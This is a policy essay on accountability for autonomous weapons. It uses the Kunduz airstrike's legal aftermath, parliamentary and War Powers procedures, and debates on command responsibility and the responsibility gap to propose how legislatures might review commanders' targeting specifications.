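Even if an autonomous aircraft had been programmed to bomb only when troops were in contact, Colonel K. could have satisfied that rule by entering his false declaration. Reviewers who checked only whether the system had followed its specification would have found nothing wrong. The record of an urgent mission therefore has to show the limits, who entered each fact, and on what evidence.

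### Five bodies and five different answers

| Body | What it could decide | What it could not decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutor | Whether to charge Colonel K. | Whether the force should change its rules | Closed the case in April 2010 |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Whether the strike complied with the mandate, orders and rules of engagement | Guilt or compensation | Found in October 2011 that he should not have ordered it |
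| German civil courts | Whether Germany owed compensation | Whether anyone had committed a crime | Finally rejected the claim in 2016 |
| Federal Constitutional Court | Whether prosecutors and lower courts had respected Hanan's constitutional rights | Whether the strike was wise | Refused to take up Hanan's complaints |
| European Court of Human Rights | Whether Germany had investigated effectively | Whether the strike itself was lawful, since Hanan's complaint concerned the investigation | Found no violation in 2021 |

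The prosecutor closed the case mainly because German law on this war crime required Colonel K. to have been certain of causing excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed that Colonel K. had expected none. The prosecutor added that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. A breach of the rules of engagement did not affect this analysis, because those rules protected civilians more strictly than the law did.

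The inquiry could examine the rules that the prosecutor had set aside. It concluded that Colonel K. had broken some of them and that, on the information available to the inquiry, the strike could not be considered proportionate. It also called his decision comprehensible, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers. Rešlová, in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a teaching case in an ICRC collection, asks students whether "comprehensible" might mean "lawful". It does not, because an officer can have understandable reasons for giving an unlawful order. A legislature that fails to separate the two judgements leaves the next commander unsure which one to follow.

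The inquiry was thorough but slow. The defence committee, which turned itself into the commission of inquiry, held 58 sittings, according to the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Verteidigungsausschusses in der 17. Wahlperiode*. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, complained that the governing majority had held 80 percent of the hearings behind closed doors, and wrote a dissenting opinion. In December 2011 the full Bundestag took note of the report. This did not by itself change any rules. The committee does seem to have learned something about procedure, because when it investigated a failed surveillance drone programme in 2013, its members agreed to question every witness in public.

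The civil courts told the families that individuals could not claim compensation directly under international law, and that German rules on state liability did not cover foreign victims of a deployment to an armed conflict overseas. They also found that Colonel K. could not have foreseen that civilians were present. The government had by then voluntarily paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 people who died and to 11 people who were injured.

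The Strasbourg judges criticised Colonel K.'s part in interviews and visits after the strike, because the investigation concerned his own responsibility. They would also have preferred that soldiers under his command had not carried out the first site inspection alone. They accepted the investigation partly because the decisive evidence, the radio recordings and infrared images, did not depend on those soldiers. Investigators had secured it immediately, and nobody could tamper with it. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) finds the ruling of no violation unconvincing. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), from a human rights organisation, calls the result disappointing but values the finding that Germany had a duty to investigate.

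An autonomous weapon should automatically send its log to someone outside the commander's unit. *Command Responsibility* (2021) would require that commanders be able to investigate why a weapon acted unexpectedly. Commanders need to do this to prevent a second error the next day, but they should not hold the only copy of the log or investigate their own choice of limits.

### Acting first and asking parliament later

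The inquiry reported two years after the bombing, and the last court ruled more than eleven years after it. Reviews that slow would not help an officer who wants to reuse a weight next week. Two existing laws let the executive act first, and they set a faster procedure for involving the legislature.

Under a German act of 2005, the government may send armed forces abroad without the Bundestag's prior consent if danger is imminent, but it must keep the Bundestag informed and request consent as soon as possible. If the Bundestag refuses, the deployment must end.

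The law's main weakness here is that the Bundestag may never vote on an urgent deployment that ends quickly. Deutscher BundeswehrVerband's *Das Pegasusurteil* (2015) recounts how German soldiers flew 132 people out of a Libyan desert town on 26 February 2011, during the civil war. Nobody was hurt, and the government never asked the Bundestag for a vote. The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) ruled that the government need not seek consent for an urgent deployment that is already over when the Bundestag could first vote, because the vote could no longer influence the operation. The government must still inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail.

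An urgent mission by an autonomous weapon may last only a few hours, so under the same principle the legislature would usually get a report and no vote. The evacuation was over for good, but another officer can load the same weight for a mission the next night, so the legislature still has something to decide. The German model is less suitable for reviewing a specification, because parliament votes yes or no on a government's decision to send troops, while the reviewer must examine an officer's particular numbers.

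The American War Powers Resolution adds a deadline of 60 days, plus up to 30 more to withdraw forces safely. The deadline is valuable because the president is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing, so supporters of the operation, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote.

In 2011 the Obama administration got around the deadline by arguing that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution, partly because American forces faced little risk. That argument would be even easier to make for a weapon with nobody aboard. Sixty days is also far too long to wait before reviewing a weight. At the rate of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, about 425 targets a day, one bad weight could govern about 25,000 attacks before the deadline.

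A legislature could borrow the default from the American law and shorten the periods. The log would reach the reviewers within 48 hours, and they would have perhaps two weeks to approve the commander's limits for reuse, change them or reject them. If they did nothing, nobody could use those limits again without fresh approval. A force would sometimes lose good limits because the reviewers were too busy to act, so it would need approved templates to fall back on. Decisions about guilt and compensation could take longer.

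### Who answers for a harmful specification?

Command responsibility is the doctrine people usually mention first. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, discuss its main elements: a relationship between a superior and a subordinate, a crime the superior knew or should have known about, and the superior's failure to prevent or repress it. The doctrine fits a general whose soldiers murder prisoners, but it fits poorly when the subordinate is a machine, because a machine cannot form the intent that would make its act a crime. Spadaro argues that understanding the doctrine's limits should guide debates about how much human control to keep.

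However, the person who wrote the specification can be responsible even if no subordinate is guilty. An officer who orders a drone to attack everything in a village is directly responsible for that order. Responsibility is harder to establish when an officer makes a careless choice without intending anything unlawful. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* explains that American versions of command responsibility require more than a foreseeable violation. The officer must have had information that gave actual warning of one. An officer who has twice seen a drone attack lorries by mistake has that warning before the third mission, but an officer who never asked for the test results may not.

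Roff (2022) would put more of the burden on the officials who review and approve weapons. They, rather than the commander, would face criminal liability if an approved weapon caused objectively foreseeable violations. This is fair when the commander stayed within the approved settings, since the officials had months to test the weapon and the commander had an hour to decide. It would be unfair if the commander had lowered the threshold below the approved range. The threat of prison might also make officials reject useful weapons.

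Designers are harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This at least gives suppliers a reason to disclose problems, since a company that told the Pentagon it had trained its drone on equal numbers of launchers and lorries might escape liability for lorries mistaken for launchers, while one that concealed this might not.

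A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. In principle, this covers every harmful specification. But the German courts left it to the victims' own state to bring the Kunduz claim, and Afghanistan's government depended on German troops for its defence. A legislature could solve this for its own country's weapons by giving victims a right to compensation without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

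### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that the problem goes deeper than gaps in the law. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for each wrongful killing.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes kill wrongly in ways that its designers and commander neither intended nor could predict.
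3. It would be unfair to blame them for those killings.
4. A machine cannot be blamed either.

Nobody could then answer for such a death, so states should not use these weapons.

Schieman attacks the third step with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others, raped and murdered a girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His leaders deserve blame for leaving him on duty, more or less independently of his blame for the crimes. Similarly, a commander who sends out a machine that cannot tell people from cattle is to blame for sending it, even if nobody could predict which barn it would attack.

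This reply works when there were warnings, as there were about Green. It is less convincing when a weapon has passed every reasonable test and then fails in a way that nobody imagined. Miller (2025) would still hold people responsible if they knew, or should have known, that the weapon was dangerously unpredictable. If they neither knew nor should have known, the death is closer to an accident, and the family is owed compensation and a change to the weapon.

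Miller also proposes an account of collective responsibility, in which people who act together towards a shared end are each individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the result. Suppose an analyst reports that a man is planting a bomb, and a drone operator fires because of that report. If the man was actually a farmer mending a pipe, neither the analyst nor the operator can shift all the responsibility for his death to the other.

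The account fits a drone crew better than it fits the people who write and use a software specification. An engineer who assumed years ago that farm buildings are empty at night had no shared plan with the commander who later attacked a launcher beside one. Miller also suggests, more practically, designing people's roles in advance so that each carries definite duties. If one named engineer had to list what the software assumes about buildings, and one named officer had to check that list against current intelligence, an inquiry could determine which of them had failed. Miller would also vary punishment according to each person's contribution, and commanders would generally face more than their subordinates.

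The Kunduz case shows that some of what people fear from autonomous weapons is already true of ordinary ones. Several institutions identified the person who chose the target, but no court convicted him or held the state liable.

### Should legislators judge officers?

The objections to letting politicians decide whether a particular officer did wrong are strong. Politicians may be trying to protect a government or attack it, and the officer lacks the safeguards of a trial. The US Constitution forbids Congress to pass laws that punish named people. The World Socialist Web Site (2015) reported that, in the Libyan case, the German court said ruling on the lawfulness of executive acts was not parliament's job.

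A defender of the TNO clause can reply that the legislature need only judge the terms. It would decide whether anyone may use a civilian weight of 10 again, and leave the officer's guilt to prosecutors and courts. This is the best reading of the clause, and it keeps reuse separate from blame. Legislators can do much of this review without knowing the officer's name, because the officer's record doesn't make the chosen weight better or worse.

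The separation will never be complete. Legislators have to ask what the officer saw to learn whether a limit was a reasonable response to an emergency, and everyone will know who the officer was if the deaths were in the news. Their hearings can also affect a trial. The German prosecutor used the minutes of hearings where the inquiry had questioned Colonel K. In 1990, a US appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced the trial witnesses. A legislature that wants frank answers about a specification should agree beforehand with prosecutors on how they may use those answers.

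The legislature's verdict should also have limited legal effect. If it rejects a weight afterwards, that cannot turn conduct that was lawful at the time into a crime. A vote beforehand is limited in a similar way, since it cannot make an unlawful weight lawful.

Legislators have another conflict of interest, which the TNO paper does not discuss. The commander writes the ethical terms only when the legislature has not supplied them, so a legislative committee that investigates a weight the commander set in a hurry may be investigating the result of the legislature's own delay. An inspector independent of the governing majority should first establish the facts, including how long the legislature had known that the weapon was in service without ethical terms.
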